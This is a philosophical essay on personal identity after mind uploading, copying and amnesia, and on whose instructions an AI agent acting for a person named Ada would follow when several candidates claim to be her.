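Lawmakers could also assign standing to uploads directly. In *3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley proposes counting each original biological individual once. After destructive uploading, the upload inherits that person's single vote and set of human rights. After a nondestructive scan, the original, the upload and any further copies have to share them, but Dearnaley doesn't say how they should divide them. He argues on grounds of fairness that a society that allows uploading should give uploads rights, because they would have human desires and would resent being second-class citizens. He adds that such a society also needs a way to count them.

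If the shares are equal, a person with n copies has 1/(n + 1) of a vote. Ada could not gain influence by copying herself, but a thief who secretly scanned her and ran nine copies would leave her with a tenth of a vote, so the rule would need a condition about consent. It would also need a standard of accuracy, because Dearnaley is willing to include a model trained on data about a person until it imitates her closely, even if nobody has emulated her neurons. Part of Ada's vote could then go to what brain emulation researchers would call a simulation.

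Splitting authority into fractions also works better for votes than for commands. An election adds up millions of votes, but if Ada and her upload each have half of her authority and send the AI opposite orders, the orders tie. Someone would have to add a rule for ties, such as making no payment unless both agree. Dearnaley himself warns against trusting uploads with great power, because they would be as self-interested as other humans but could run faster and copy themselves.

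### Weir's dilemma

Ada could not learn from a rule about votes or funds whether she would wake up after destructive uploading, and she would probably want to know if she were considering it. Weir argues that transhumanists who hope to survive this way rely on two incompatible views of identity. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death.

Transhumanists usually say uploading is desirable because they themselves would escape death and enjoy a much better life. Weir, following Parfit, thinks this reason makes sense only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact beyond any physical or psychological continuity. But when transhumanists explain why uploading would work, they say a person is a pattern of memories, values and causal links, which a computer could preserve. On that view identity consists in continuity, and Parfit argued that identity of this kind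 is not what matters.

Suppose surgeons replaced half of Ada's brain with silicon circuits. If identity consists in continuity, whether the patient is still Ada depends on how much continuity people decide to require. It would be strange for something as important as her survival to depend on a partly arbitrary decision. She could still value the continuity for its own sake. Weir thinks many people would not value it this way, and that those who did should prefer modest enhancements, which preserve more of it.

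If identity is instead a deep further fact, nobody has a good reason to expect it to follow the data into a computer. Chalmers argues that a person would survive the replacement of 1% of her brain with silicon, and so would survive each later step. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having his whole brain replaced by Lego. Silicon, unlike Lego, would preserve the brain's functions, but this difference helps Chalmers only if preserving the functions preserves the person, which is what he set out to show. A superintelligent AI could not settle the matter by calculation either, because on the further-fact view, facts about identity are logically independent of all physical and psychological facts.

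The dilemma depends on Parfit's claim that identity would not matter if it consisted in continuity, so someone who accepts Sosa's argument about cubes can escape it. It is also less of a problem for anyone who wants an upload for a purpose other than survival. Ada might mainly want someone with her knowledge and judgment to keep running the fund, and Relation R would be enough for that.

On either view of identity, asking whether the upload is Ada would do little to help her AI decide whom to obey. If identity consists in continuity, people would have to decide how much continuity to require, but they could instead decide directly whom the AI should obey. If identity is a deep further fact, the AI would have no way of finding out whether the upload was Ada.

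## A scan that leaves the original alive

Suppose the laboratory scans Ada at noon on Monday and starts the upload on Tuesday morning. On Monday evening, Ada telephones a scientist who has applied for a large grant. He admits that he exaggerated his results, and she decides to turn him down. The upload doesn't know about the call and remembers intending to approve the grant when it was scanned, so in its first message on Tuesday it tells the AI to pay, while Ada tells the AI not to.

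Chalmers describes the same situation using himself as the example. After a nondestructive scan there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original body and brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally think he is the original and DigiDave is at best a copy. Chalmers thinks that DigiDave presumably has some rights, but that Dave's possessions and friends seem to stay with BioDave. The natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave.

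It is more certain that BioDave, the original, would keep Dave's house and friends than that he would keep them because he is Dave. He might keep them only because he never left them, whereas DigiDave, the upload, would have to ask for them. Even a philosopher who thought neither was Dave could expect the neighbours to go on treating BioDave as before.

### What each theory implies

By Wednesday there are two candidates for being Ada, the woman at home and the upload. According to biological theories, only the woman at home is Ada, because she has Ada's organism, body and brain and the upload has none of them. On this view, the AI should not pay. Psychological theorists who require continuity to have its normal cause, the same living brain, agree.

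If psychological continuity can have any reliable cause, the upload is also psychologically continuous with Ada. Without a rule about branching, both candidates would be Ada, so they would be the same person. That person would both know and not know about the telephone call, which is impossible.

The non-branching condition avoids the contradiction by disqualifying both the original and the copy. If authority depends on being Ada, the AI no longer has a principal, even though Ada got up from the scanner unharmed. This could happen without her consent. Olson points out that, for all he knows, Martians could be scanning his brain and running a copy at this moment. He could then cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing, including the new person who finished the sentence. This would also be a security problem for an AI, because a thief could end Ada's authority by secretly copying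 her, and an AI with access to a scanner could eliminate its own principal the same way.

Gustafsson (2019), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that anyone who explains personal persistence by a continuity relation that can branch needs a rule for cases where it does, but that previous versions of this rule are inadequate. An obvious amendment is to say that if only one continuer has the old body, that continuer is the original person. Olson agrees that this sounds right, but he thinks psychological theorists have no good reason for it. They already accept that a person can survive uploading without any material continuity, so they need to explain why it matters once there is a second continuer.

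Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within certain limits. Here that is the woman at home, though it could have been the upload if the scan had destroyed Ada's brain. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for someone's survival to depend on what else exists. This objection is serious for a theory of survival but less serious for a rule about authority. It is not strange, for example, for a deputy director to be in charge only while the director is away.

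On Lewis's multiple-occupancy view, the AI had two principals all along. They never disagreed before the scan because they shared every thought, and both are still legitimate principals afterward.

On a narrative account, the woman and the upload share a life story up to noon on Monday and have separate ones afterwards. On Schechtman's person-life view, Ada's place in other people's lives also matters. By the time the upload starts, her sister, her colleagues and her bank have been dealing with the woman at home as usual, so she already fills that place. It might be different if Ada had announced that she was retiring and that the upload would take over the fund. Toomey argues in *Legal Personal Identity* that private law implicitly identifies people by something like their self-narratives, not simply by their bodies. If that is right, a court could not dismiss the upload just because it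 lacked Ada's body, but it would still have two claimants with the same story up to Monday.

Parfit (1993) argues in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* that Relation R cannot be identity once it branches. It still connects Ada at noon on Monday with both the woman at home and the upload, but it does not connect Ada on Monday evening with the upload, which inherited nothing from her after the scan. So only the woman at home is continuous with the person who decided against the grant.

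*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Relation R, by Parfit's own definitions, also holds between the original and the copy after they branch, which is a further unwelcome result. The woman at home would then have what matters in survival if she died on Thursday and the upload kept running. Requiring the psychological chains to run only forwards in time might prevent this, since neither the woman nor the upload developed out of the other after the scan.

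### Branching identity

Some writers on uploading accept that Ada continues as both the woman at home and the upload. According to *psychological branching identity*, her consciousness continues in any conscious being that has at least half of the psychological structure she had when she was scanned. The threshold of one half comes from patients who survive the loss of a cerebral hemisphere. Both the woman and the upload meet it, and they become different selves as their experiences diverge.

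Defenders of this view use a variant of Chalmers's argument about gradually replacing neurons, in which control passes back and forth between the neurons and the devices replacing them every 30 milliseconds or so, too fast for anyone to perceive. If the person existed only while the neurons were in control, a new person would have to appear partway through a single moment of experience, with no effect on behaviour. This is some reason to think that a person's consciousness could continue in a machine, but a much weaker reason to think that she could continue as two people, because the neurons and the devices take turns and there is never more than one stream of consciousness.

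The view also has to be reconciled with the transitivity of identity. If "continues as" means "is identical with", then by transitivity the woman at home on Wednesday and the upload are one person, which is the same contradiction that arose for Lefty and Righty. A defender could deny that personal identity is transitive, but would then lose much of what makes identity useful to an AI. Normally, if the sender of a message is Ada and Ada founded the fund, then the sender founded the fund. This inference relies on the principle that whatever is true of Ada is true of anyone identical with her, and transitivity follows from the same principle.

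Another suggestion is that W and U were the same person on Monday but are different people on Wednesday. Schwarz's *Bader against contingent and occasional identity* summarises an objection by the philosopher Ralf Bader, restated here with invented names. Suppose Ada and Beth split at the same moment, and one half of Ada fuses with one half of Beth to make a third woman, Clara. If identity can vary with time, then before the split Clara was the same person as Ada and the same person as Beth. But Ada and Beth were two people. The supposed identity is therefore not transitive even at a single time, and Bader concludes that it is not really identity.

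Saying that W and U remain one person until their experiences differ doesn't help. Demarest argues in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)* that two continuers are distinct simply because the earlier person branched, whether or not their properties conflict. Ada's upload also starts without her memories of Monday evening, so the two never match.

Defenders of branching identity have a better reply. They define personal identity as whatever preserves the continuity of consciousness, rather than as numerical identity, and a stream of consciousness might divide as a river does. This version is consistent, but it is close to Parfit's claim that the relation that matters in survival can hold between one person and two later people at once. It also gives Ada's AI no reason to prefer one message to the other.

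Many non-philosophers readily accept branching. In an experiment from Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, 50 people read about Derek, whose teletransporter on Earth produces one figure in his wife's apartment on Venus and another in his mother's on Mars. Seventy per cent said that Derek hugged both women. Weaver and Turri got similar results with a brain transplant, and with a story in which Derek spent up to a week in both places. But Derek's house on Earth is empty after he uses the machine, so neither figure has his original body and readers have little reason to favour one over the other.

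*Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports experiments that are closer to Ada's case. When people imagined being duplicated while the original remained, most chose a single continuer if they had any reason to favour one. Killing the original in the story made people more likely to identify with the copy, and reviving it drew them back to the original, as a closest-continuer theorist would predict. In a separate experiment, the original body disappeared and left two identical successors. People were less inclined to say that both were the original when asked about practical matters, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. Authority over a fund is also a practical matter, so people may be less willing to grant it to two Adas than to say that Derek hugged two women. These findings do not establish who Ada is, although on Schechtman's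 view people's responses would help decide it.

### Scans that stay in storage

On Monday night the scan is only a file. Nobody is running it, so it has no thoughts and is not psychologically continuous with anyone. If the laboratory never runs it, nearly every theory implies that Ada goes on as before and keeps her authority. If someone runs it later, psychological theorists have difficulty saying what her status was while the file was in storage.

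Yi (2013) argues in *Delayed Fission and the Standard Psychological View of Personal Identity* that anyone who identifies people by non-branching psychological continuity has three serious options in such a case, all implausible.

| When Ada ceases to exist | Woman at home on Monday evening | Woman at home on Wednesday | Upload on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the scan | not Ada | not Ada | not Ada |
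| When the upload starts | Ada | not Ada | not Ada |
| At neither time | Ada | Ada | not Ada |

If Ada ceases to exist at the scan only if a copy is later run, then the identity of the woman who telephones on Monday evening depends on whether the laboratory runs the copy on Tuesday. On Monday, she could not yet know whether she was the woman who lay down in the scanner. Her AI would not know either, and if the file stayed in storage, the AI might not learn for decades whose instructions it had been following.

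If Ada ceases to exist when the upload starts, she could be replaced while she is speaking, as in Olson's story about the Martians. Yi adds that the upload is not an equal candidate for being Ada. When surgeons divide a brain, both successors inherit the patient's mental states from just before the operation, whereas the upload inherits nothing from Ada as she was on Tuesday morning.

It is more believable that the woman at home is Ada throughout, but Yi thinks psychological theorists have trouble explaining why. If the upload started a few seconds after the scan, it and the woman would have almost the same psychology, and the main difference would be that she had Ada's body. Theorists who preferred her for that reason would be relying partly on a physical criterion. After a longer delay, the two would also differ psychologically, because the woman would have had experiences and made decisions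 that the file does not contain. Theorists would still have to explain why the woman just after the scan was Ada and the upload, at the moment it starts, is not, even though it has the same mental states and inherited them from the same person.

A long delay could even favour the upload. If the laboratory runs the file after twenty years, the upload wakes with the memories and values of the woman who wrote the AI's instructions, while Ada has since lost many of those memories and values. If authority depended on connectedness with the author of the instructions, the AI should obey the upload and ignore Ada. But Ada would then lose control of her fund just because she had gradually changed her mind, and the AI would restore decisions she had spent twenty years revising.

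The case for treating the file as Ada is stronger if she dies before anyone runs it. Chalmers observes that a closest-continuer theorist might count even a much later upload as survival once the original is gone. He also points out that people who preserve their brains today have to leave instructions for a technology that does not yet exist, and that their views about uploading may affect those instructions. Ada could likewise tell her AI whether to take orders from a stored scan that someone runs after her death.

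### Leaving authority with the original

While Ada is alive and the upload has only just started, most of these theorists can accept that the AI should keep taking instructions from her, unless she has arranged something else. Biological and closest-continuer theorists think that the woman at home is Ada. Schechtman's view will usually support her too, because she still has Ada's place in other people's lives. Followers of Parfit think that the upload has just as much of what matters in survival, but they can agree that this does not entitle it to control a bank account. The arrangement also stops anyone from gaining or removing authority by secretly making a copy.

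Strict non-branching theorists think neither the woman at home nor the upload is Ada, so they have to deny that the woman has a better claim. They could still leave her in charge for convenience, but not because she wrote the instructions. Followers of Lewis have the opposite problem, since they think both wrote the instructions. Defenders of branching identity see no reason to regard either as the real Ada.

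Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, gives a moral reason for counting both the original and the copy as the person who was scanned, similar to his argument about McCoy. If a harmless scan ended a person's existence, a fraudster could presumably escape punishment by copying herself. This is a fairly good reason to hold both responsible for a crime committed before the scan. It does not extend easily to authority, because two people cannot each have the final say over the same payment, even though they can each serve a sentence for the same fraud.

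The upload would also have a complaint. It remembers building up the fund, but it wakes with no money, no home and no say in its life's work. Chalmers concedes that if Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, and survival is what matters, there are uncomfortable questions about whether DigiDave should have the same rights as BioDave. The complaint would be especially hard to dismiss if Ada had paid for the scan because she expected to wake up as the upload.

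## Destructive uploading

In Ada's second case, the scan destroys her brain. The laboratory starts the upload the next morning, and the upload writes to the AI to approve a large grant. Nobody else claims to be Ada, so the AI only has to decide whether she wrote the message or died in the scanner. Ignoring the message would lock her out of her own fund if she survived, while obeying it would let someone else spend her money if she died.

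After a nondestructive scan, most theorists could agree to leave authority with the woman at home. Destructive uploading leaves no woman at home, and the theories disagree more sharply. If authority follows identity, the theories have these implications for the AI.

| Theory | Is the upload Ada? | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Organism, body and brain theories | No | Treat Ada as dead and the upload as someone new |
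| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | No | Treat Ada as dead and the upload as someone new |
| Non-branching psychological continuity with any reliable cause | Yes | Obey the upload as Ada |
| Closest-continuer theory | Yes, if an upload is close enough to count | Obey the upload as Ada |
| Lewis's multiple occupancy | Yes, if nobody ever runs another copy | Obey the upload as Ada |
| Schechtman's person-life view | Probably, if other people come to treat it as Ada | See how her family, colleagues and bank respond |
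| Korsgaard's agency view | Probably, if it takes up her whole life | Obey the upload, especially if Ada arranged the scan |
| Further-fact view | Nobody can find out | No clear instruction |

If the AI treated Ada as dead, it would stop acting for her, as a human agent does on learning that a principal has died, and wait for whoever took over the fund. It would still have to consider the upload's interests, as it would any other person's.

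The law might settle whether the principal persists before philosophers do. Technicians who preserve human brains today must wait for a pronouncement of legal death. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, point out that starting earlier would preserve the brain better. (Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them.) If Ada's scan followed current practice, she would be legally dead before the upload existed, and an AI that relied on official records would already have stopped taking her instructions.

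### From nondestructive to destructive uploading

Chalmers gives one argument that people do not survive destructive uploading and another that they do. He finds both suggestive, though they cannot both be sound. The pessimistic argument, applied to Ada, is as follows.

1. In nondestructive uploading, the upload is not Ada.
2. If the upload is not Ada in nondestructive uploading, it is not Ada in destructive uploading.
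3. So in destructive uploading, the upload is not Ada.

The argument is appealing because the laboratory could read the same information and run the same program in both cases, so it is hard to see how destroying a brain in one room could turn a program in another room into Ada.

Defenders of branching identity hold that the upload is Ada even when the original survives, though their view has difficulties with transitivity. Parfit's followers accept that the upload is not identical to Ada in that case, but they argue that if it gives her what matters in survival while the original is alive, it also does so when only the upload is left. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. It could reassure Ada before the scan, but her AI could not use it to determine whether the upload had inherited her authority along with her memories.

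Closest-continuer theorists, and others who accept a non-branching condition, reject the inference from the nondestructive case to the destructive one. They think the upload in the destructive case is Ada only because the woman at home is gone, and they accept the familiar drawback that her survival depends on what else exists.

An AI that adopted this view would also give some people a motive for murder. A thief who had secretly copied Ada would gain nothing while she lived, but killing her might make the copy her closest continuer and put it in charge of the fund. Inheritance creates a similar motive, so many legal systems bar killers from inheriting. Ada's AI could similarly refuse to obey any upload whose makers had killed her without her consent. This rule would protect her fund, but it would only be about who has authority over the AI, since a murderer's motives can't affect whether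 the copy is Ada.

### From gradual to instant uploading

Chalmers's optimistic argument begins with a slower procedure. Every month, surgeons replace another 1% of Ada's brain with silicon circuits that do the same work. After 100 months, no biological part is left.

1. Ada survives gradual uploading.
2. If Ada survives gradual uploading, she survives instant destructive uploading.
3. So Ada survives instant destructive uploading.

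The case for her surviving the gradual procedure is that no single month's change seems large enough to end her existence. If she is the same person after each month as before it, then by the transitivity of identity she is the same person at the end. Surgeons could divide any month's work into smaller and smaller steps, so anyone who thinks that one particular month is fatal would eventually have to accept that the loss of a single neuron kills her.

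A critic could say instead that Ada gradually ceases to exist. But brains replace much of their matter during ordinary life, so the critic needs to explain why this doesn't slowly kill everyone. Organism theorists can reply that ordinary replacement substitutes living matter for living matter, while the surgeons substitute silicon, but these theorists still can't say when the organism would cease to exist.

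Chalmers also appeals to the stream of consciousness. If Ada stays awake throughout, replacing one neuron will not interrupt her experience, so a single stream runs from the first operation to the last. He takes this as very strong evidence that the same person is there at the end. Keith Wiley, who is much more confident than Chalmers that people could survive uploading, does not think identity needs such a stream. In an essay for Carboncopies, he ties identity to the memories a person has in the "specious present", the short span she experiences as now. If he is right, we cannot tell whether Ada survives from whether her stream is unbroken, as in the gradual procedure, or broken, as in the instant one.

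Chalmers argues from gradual to instant uploading by imagining the surgery done faster and faster. It is hard to believe that Ada would survive if the surgery took years but not hours, or hours but not minutes, and instant replacement is the limit of this series. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best response is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. Similarly, a ship is arguably still the same ship after carpenters replace its planks one at a time, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He adds that the question about the ship may be partly verbal, while the question about survival seems deeper.

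Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading and gradual replacement have little in common except a name. He compares uploading to faxing, in which a machine sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper and the original stays behind. Uploading likewise sends information from a source to a separate receiver. Gradual replacement is more like changing the fibres of one sheet until none of the originals is left, which sends nothing to a receiver, however quickly it is done. Goldwater concludes that Ada's survival with a silicon brain would be no reason to expect her to survive a scan.

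This objection works well when the circuits stay inside Ada's skull. But Chalmers also allows a version in which a computer elsewhere takes over each part's work and communicates with the rest of the brain by radio. By the end, all of Ada's thinking happens outside her body, although her surgeons have never made a complete copy and sent it anywhere. Goldwater's division between replacing parts and transmitting information does not clearly cover this case.

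Olson doubted whether anyone thought that people could survive gradual uploading but not the all-at-once kind. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that this view is rational. Olson's own claim that a material thing can't replace all its parts at once suggests one reason for it, since a brain might still survive gradual replacement if it kept 99% of its parts from one month to the next.

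### Wiley and Koene on speed and distance

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that it is a mistake to treat the two procedures differently. They link them through a third procedure, instant replacement inside the skull. Tiny devices settle beside Ada's neurons and learn what each one does, and then someone flips a switch and the devices all take over at once. Wiley and Koene stipulate that all three procedures would produce artificial brains identical down to the last atom.

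Compared with the scan, the instant replacement differs mainly in distance. Each device sits roughly 10 to 100 micrometres from its neuron, whereas the laboratory might build its copy several metres away. Wiley and Koene think that any maximum distance for survival would be arbitrary. It would be just as strange if survival faded with distance, so that a copy built across the corridor was less Ada than one built beside her bed. They add that the tiny moves inside the skull come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres in total. With about 86 billion neurons and a move of 10 micrometres for each, the sum is

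86,000,000,000 × 0.00001 m = 860,000 m, or 860 km.

This total proves little because no single thing travels that far. If everyone in a stadium moves one seat to the left, the moves may add up to many kilometres, but nobody has left the stadium. Wiley and Koene are more convincing when they make the simpler point that it is hard to see why a few metres should make the difference between life and death.

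Wiley and Koene then compare the instant replacement with the slow one. Even the slow procedure would be fast by surgical standards, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Chalmers's 100 months would still require more than 300 a second. Wiley and Koene find no rate above which the person would plausibly die rather than survive. They also argue that no measurement of the finished brain could reveal how quickly the neurons were replaced. A link between speed and survival would therefore be undetectable, and they reject it on grounds of simplicity.

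But the history of the finished brain is also relevant evidence. Olson observes that an atom-for-atom copy of the Rosetta Stone would still be a replica, because craftsmen carved the original in the second century BC. Hospital records could show whether Ada's neurons had been replaced a few at a time or all at once, even if examining her new brain could not. Anyone who thinks that she is a material thing has a reason to care about that difference, so Wiley and Koene have not shown that selective optimists are confused.

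Wiley and Koene show that selective optimists need to explain how fast is too fast. Their argument also leaves room to reject both procedures, but they recommend accepting both because, like Walker, they regard the old brain and the new one as two tokens of one type.

### What could get from the brain to the computer

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, philosophers who replied to Chalmers, doubt that a person could move from her brain to a computer. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they object that she would have to do so almost instantly, and that "this sort of motion is oddly discontinuous". Nobody could trace her path step by step, as they could if surgeons carried her brain across the room. Corabi and Schneider also argue that uploading would involve a gap in the person's existence, and that material things cannot have such gaps. Ada's case has such a gap overnight, when her brain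 no longer exists and nobody has started the program.

Wiley and Koene reply that a mind, unlike a brain, has no location, so it does not have to cross the space between the brain and the upload. This removes the problem of the jump for anyone who accepts it. An animalist will not accept it, because on that view Ada is a sixty-kilogram organism and has a location.

Olson says he cannot understand the argument that material things can't have gaps in their existence, but he suspects the better reason behind it is that a material thing has to cause itself to continue. Ada needs food, air and sometimes doctors, but these only help a process that her body carries on. After the scan, the laboratory's equipment does everything. A psychological theorist can answer that Ada does contribute, since the upload has its beliefs because she had them. The dispute then returns to whether a causal link through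 a scanner is the right kind.

Corabi and Schneider raise a similar objection to gradual uploading. Goldwater reports their claim that, however long the process takes, there must be a dramatic moment when the computer puts the data together and a new mind begins. Chalmers answered that they had misunderstood the procedure, because surgeons would replace the neurons one by one and no such moment would occur. He is right about the procedure he describes, but his answer does not help with Ada's scan, where such a moment plainly occurs when someone starts the program.

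Massimo Pigliucci, who also replied to Chalmers, is more pessimistic. According to a summary published by the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, he gives four reasons to doubt that uploads would be conscious and one main reason, based on teletransportation, to doubt that anybody would survive as one. In Parfit's version of the teletransportation thought experiment, a machine scans and destroys a traveller's body, and a second machine on another planet builds a replica from new matter. *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a blog post that criticises his argument, describes him as finding it self-evident that Captain Kirk dies whenever he uses the transporter in *Star Trek*. If transporters kill people, destructive uploading presumably does too.

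The comparison with teletransportation is fair. Teletransportation even keeps more of the traveller than uploading does, since the replica is a living human body. But many philosophers think the traveller survives, so Pigliucci needs an argument as well as the example. He also charges that supporters of uploading rely on a kind of dualism, because they think the mind can leave the brain. The blogger replies that supporters need only the distinction between software and hardware that everyone accepts when using a computer.

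Goldwater argues that a mind could be uploaded only if it were an abstract object, like a program, which can run on a thousand machines at once. A novel is abstract too, like the play in Walker's comparison, so it can survive the loss of its manuscript. A painting is a particular object and is lost if its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are. Ada would have to be like the novel to survive the scan. Goldwater thinks most psychological theorists make her more like the painting, because they assume that at most one of two exact duplicates could be the real person. He points out that their favourite examples involve moving a particular thing. When the prince's soul enters the cobbler, or surgeons transplant a brain, the memories travel with whatever stores them.

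Goldwater is right that these examples do not show that anyone could survive a scan. But a psychological theorist need not think that survival requires anything to move from the brain to the computer. A chess club can continue after all its members have changed and it has moved to another town, provided that the later members took over its rules and business from the earlier ones. The club is neither a physical object that someone could mail nor an abstract object that two towns could have at once. If people persist in a similar way, Ada could continue in the computer without anyone having transmitted her. Goldwater's argument therefore works best against people who think of a mind as a thing that the laboratory transfers from the brain to the computer.

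### Whether an abstract object could have authority

If Ada is abstract, she may be unable to give orders. Olson thinks that abstract patterns can't do or change anything, which would rule out approving a grant. Goldwater suggests in reply that perhaps some abstract objects can change, since authors revise their novels, and that people can credit an abstract object with what its physical instances do. For example, someone who believed he was an immaterial soul could still truly say that he ran fast, although only his body ran.

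A corporation is not any particular human body, but it can own a fund and instruct an agent because rules specify who can sign for it. If Ada were an abstract pattern, she could exercise authority in the same way, through whichever instance was entitled to sign for her. But every accurate copy would be an instance of her, so a separate rule would have to determine which one had that right. That rule would work equally well if the copies were all new people.

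It is also unclear which pattern Ada is. An hour after it starts, the upload has formed memories that are not in the file. If Ada is exactly the pattern in the file, the upload is no longer an instance of her. If she is a pattern that can change, as a novel can go through several editions, there must be some way to distinguish a revised Ada from a different person. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) identifies this as the real weakness in the idea of uploading, because its supporters reduce minds to formal patterns and then assume that they can still tell one mind from another. A publisher can decide which edition of a novel is authoritative, but Ada's AI could ask someone to make that decision about her only if she had appointed them beforehand.

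### What philosophers and others believe

The 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers included a question on whether teletransportation with new matter is survival or death, but none on uploading. Chalmers, who also breaks the answers down by theory of identity, reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, gives a slightly lower count for survival, 337 answers or about 36%, and notes that the question included no further detail.

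| View of personal identity | Share of all respondents | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Psychological theorists gave about three-fifths of the answers for survival (0.34 × 0.67 is roughly 0.23, out of a total of 0.38), but more than a fifth of them chose death. Some of those who chose death may think that psychological continuity needs its normal cause, although the survey did not ask for reasons. Telling an AI to use "the psychological view" would therefore not give it an answer that the view's supporters agree on.

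The organisers ran a larger survey in 2020, which 1,785 philosophers (23% of those invited) completed. On teletransportation, 35% now favoured survival and 40% death. The new survey covered many more departments, so the difference does not show that philosophers had changed their minds. It also included a question about mind uploading, described only as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54% towards death.

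Philosophers were more doubtful about uploading than about teletransportation. One likely reason is that an upload has no living body. Some respondents may also have doubted that it would be conscious. The figures do not show how many were selective optimists, because the question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual.

People who work on preserving brains give nearly the opposite answer. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 biostasis practitioners to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did. For one question, respondents imagined the best possible emulation as a way of reviving themselves. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that it would be genuine revival, five (23%) leaned the other way or firmly rejected the idea, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who join the field are likely to be optimistic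 about it. Expertise in preserving tissue also does not settle whether an accurate emulation would be the same person.

*The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* asked respondents how much they cared about their future selves, and 43% claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. This answer baffled the survey's author. It is less baffling on Parfit's view, because someone can care fully about a psychological successor without believing that the successor is numerically the same person. The figure therefore does not show that 43% believed they would survive.

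One of the biostasis practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone who looked forward to uploading would still be enthusiastic about it. An emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be upset to learn what it was. Likewise, if Ada believed she would survive the scan, an accurate upload will report that she did. If she believed the scan would kill her, it may report just as sincerely that Ada is dead. Her AI could learn from either report what Ada used to think, but not whether she was right.

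Non-philosophers' judgments about survival vary with the fate of the original, as they did in De Freitas and Rips's duplication stories. Attitudes to death may also influence what people think of uploading. In a survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to morally approve of mind uploading. Moral approval differs from a judgment about survival, but people who dislike uploading may be quicker to call it death.

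Greene and Sullivan, in *What Matters in Psychological Continuity?*, discuss a bias that leads people to tend to see changes for the better as revealing who they really are and to disown changes for the worse. Philosophers' thought experiments often involve illness or disability, so they may provoke a feeling of loss that has nothing to do with identity. In one of McMahan's cases, a young patient can survive a fatal disease only through a treatment that erases her memories and transforms her character, and many people would be reluctant to take it. Greene and Sullivan compare her with a working-class student who wins a place at an elite university, knowing that it will permanently change her personality and values. Few people would regard such a change as anything like dying.

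The comparison is imperfect, because the student keeps her memories and changes over five years. But it is still a good reason to be careful about judgments on uploading, since "suicide" and "migration" could both describe the same scan. Researchers could test for the bias by telling one group that Ada chose the scan to escape a painful illness and another that her employer forced it on her. If the two groups disagreed about whether she survived, at least some of their answers would reflect how they felt about the scan rather than their view of what a person is.

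Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave just as before, most will come to believe that people survive gradual uploading. He is probably right, and on Schechtman's view their acceptance would help make that belief true. But the first patients would presumably have the operation to treat a disease, and their families would see them get better. Greene and Sullivan's work suggests that this improvement alone could make the families more willing to believe that the patient is still the same person.

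## Amnesia before and after uploading

In Ada's third case, an illness erases her memories of the last ten years, and there is no scan. During those years she founded the fund and gave the AI its instructions. She remembers neither, so she writes to ask what the AI is.

An upload could send the same message. Suppose a laboratory scanned Ada nondestructively ten years ago, a few weeks before she founded the fund. This year she chooses destructive uploading, but the new recording is unreadable, so the technicians run the old one. The upload wakes up believing that no time has passed since the first scan. It has never heard of the fund and asks why a program is spending Ada's money.

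The woman and the upload would fail the same memory test. But she lived through those ten years and has forgotten them, while nothing from them ever reached the upload.

### Locke on forgetting

In *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke considers a man who has permanently lost all memory of part of his life but still says "I did that" about his actions then. Locke replies that this "I" refers only to the man. If the same man has separate consciousnesses at different times, and neither has access to the other, he is a different person at each time. Locke thought the law reflected this view, since courts did not punish a madman for what he had done while sane, or a sane man for what he had done while mad.

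If Ada has lost her memories for good, on this account she is the same human being who signed the AI's instructions but not the same person. If the memories might come back, the argument does not yet apply, and Locke knew that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. An AI that followed this account might therefore have to wait decades to learn whether its principal still existed.

Locke also asks why courts punish a drunkard for something he cannot remember doing. He answers that they can prove the deed, while the drunkard can't prove that he doesn't remember it. Ada would face the same difficulty, because someone who regretted promising a grant could pretend to have forgotten it. The date on the upload's file proves that the upload remembers nothing after that date, so by Locke's reasoning it has a better excuse than Ada does.

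Locke's account is fairly attractive for blame but much less so for authority, because he applied it to rewards as well as punishments. If Ada is not the person who lived through the last ten years, she doesn't owe that person's debts, but she also has no claim to what that person earned. Few people would accept that a patient recovering from a brain illness no longer owns her house because she can't remember buying it.

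### What profound amnesia leaves intact

The usual reply to Reid's objection, which links the general to the boy through the officer's memories, doesn't help Ada. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a case in which the general and the officer both remember only the boy, so no chain of memories leads from the general back to the officer. Ada's case is similar. Last month she remembered the woman of eleven years ago, and after her illness she still does, but she remembers nothing of last month.

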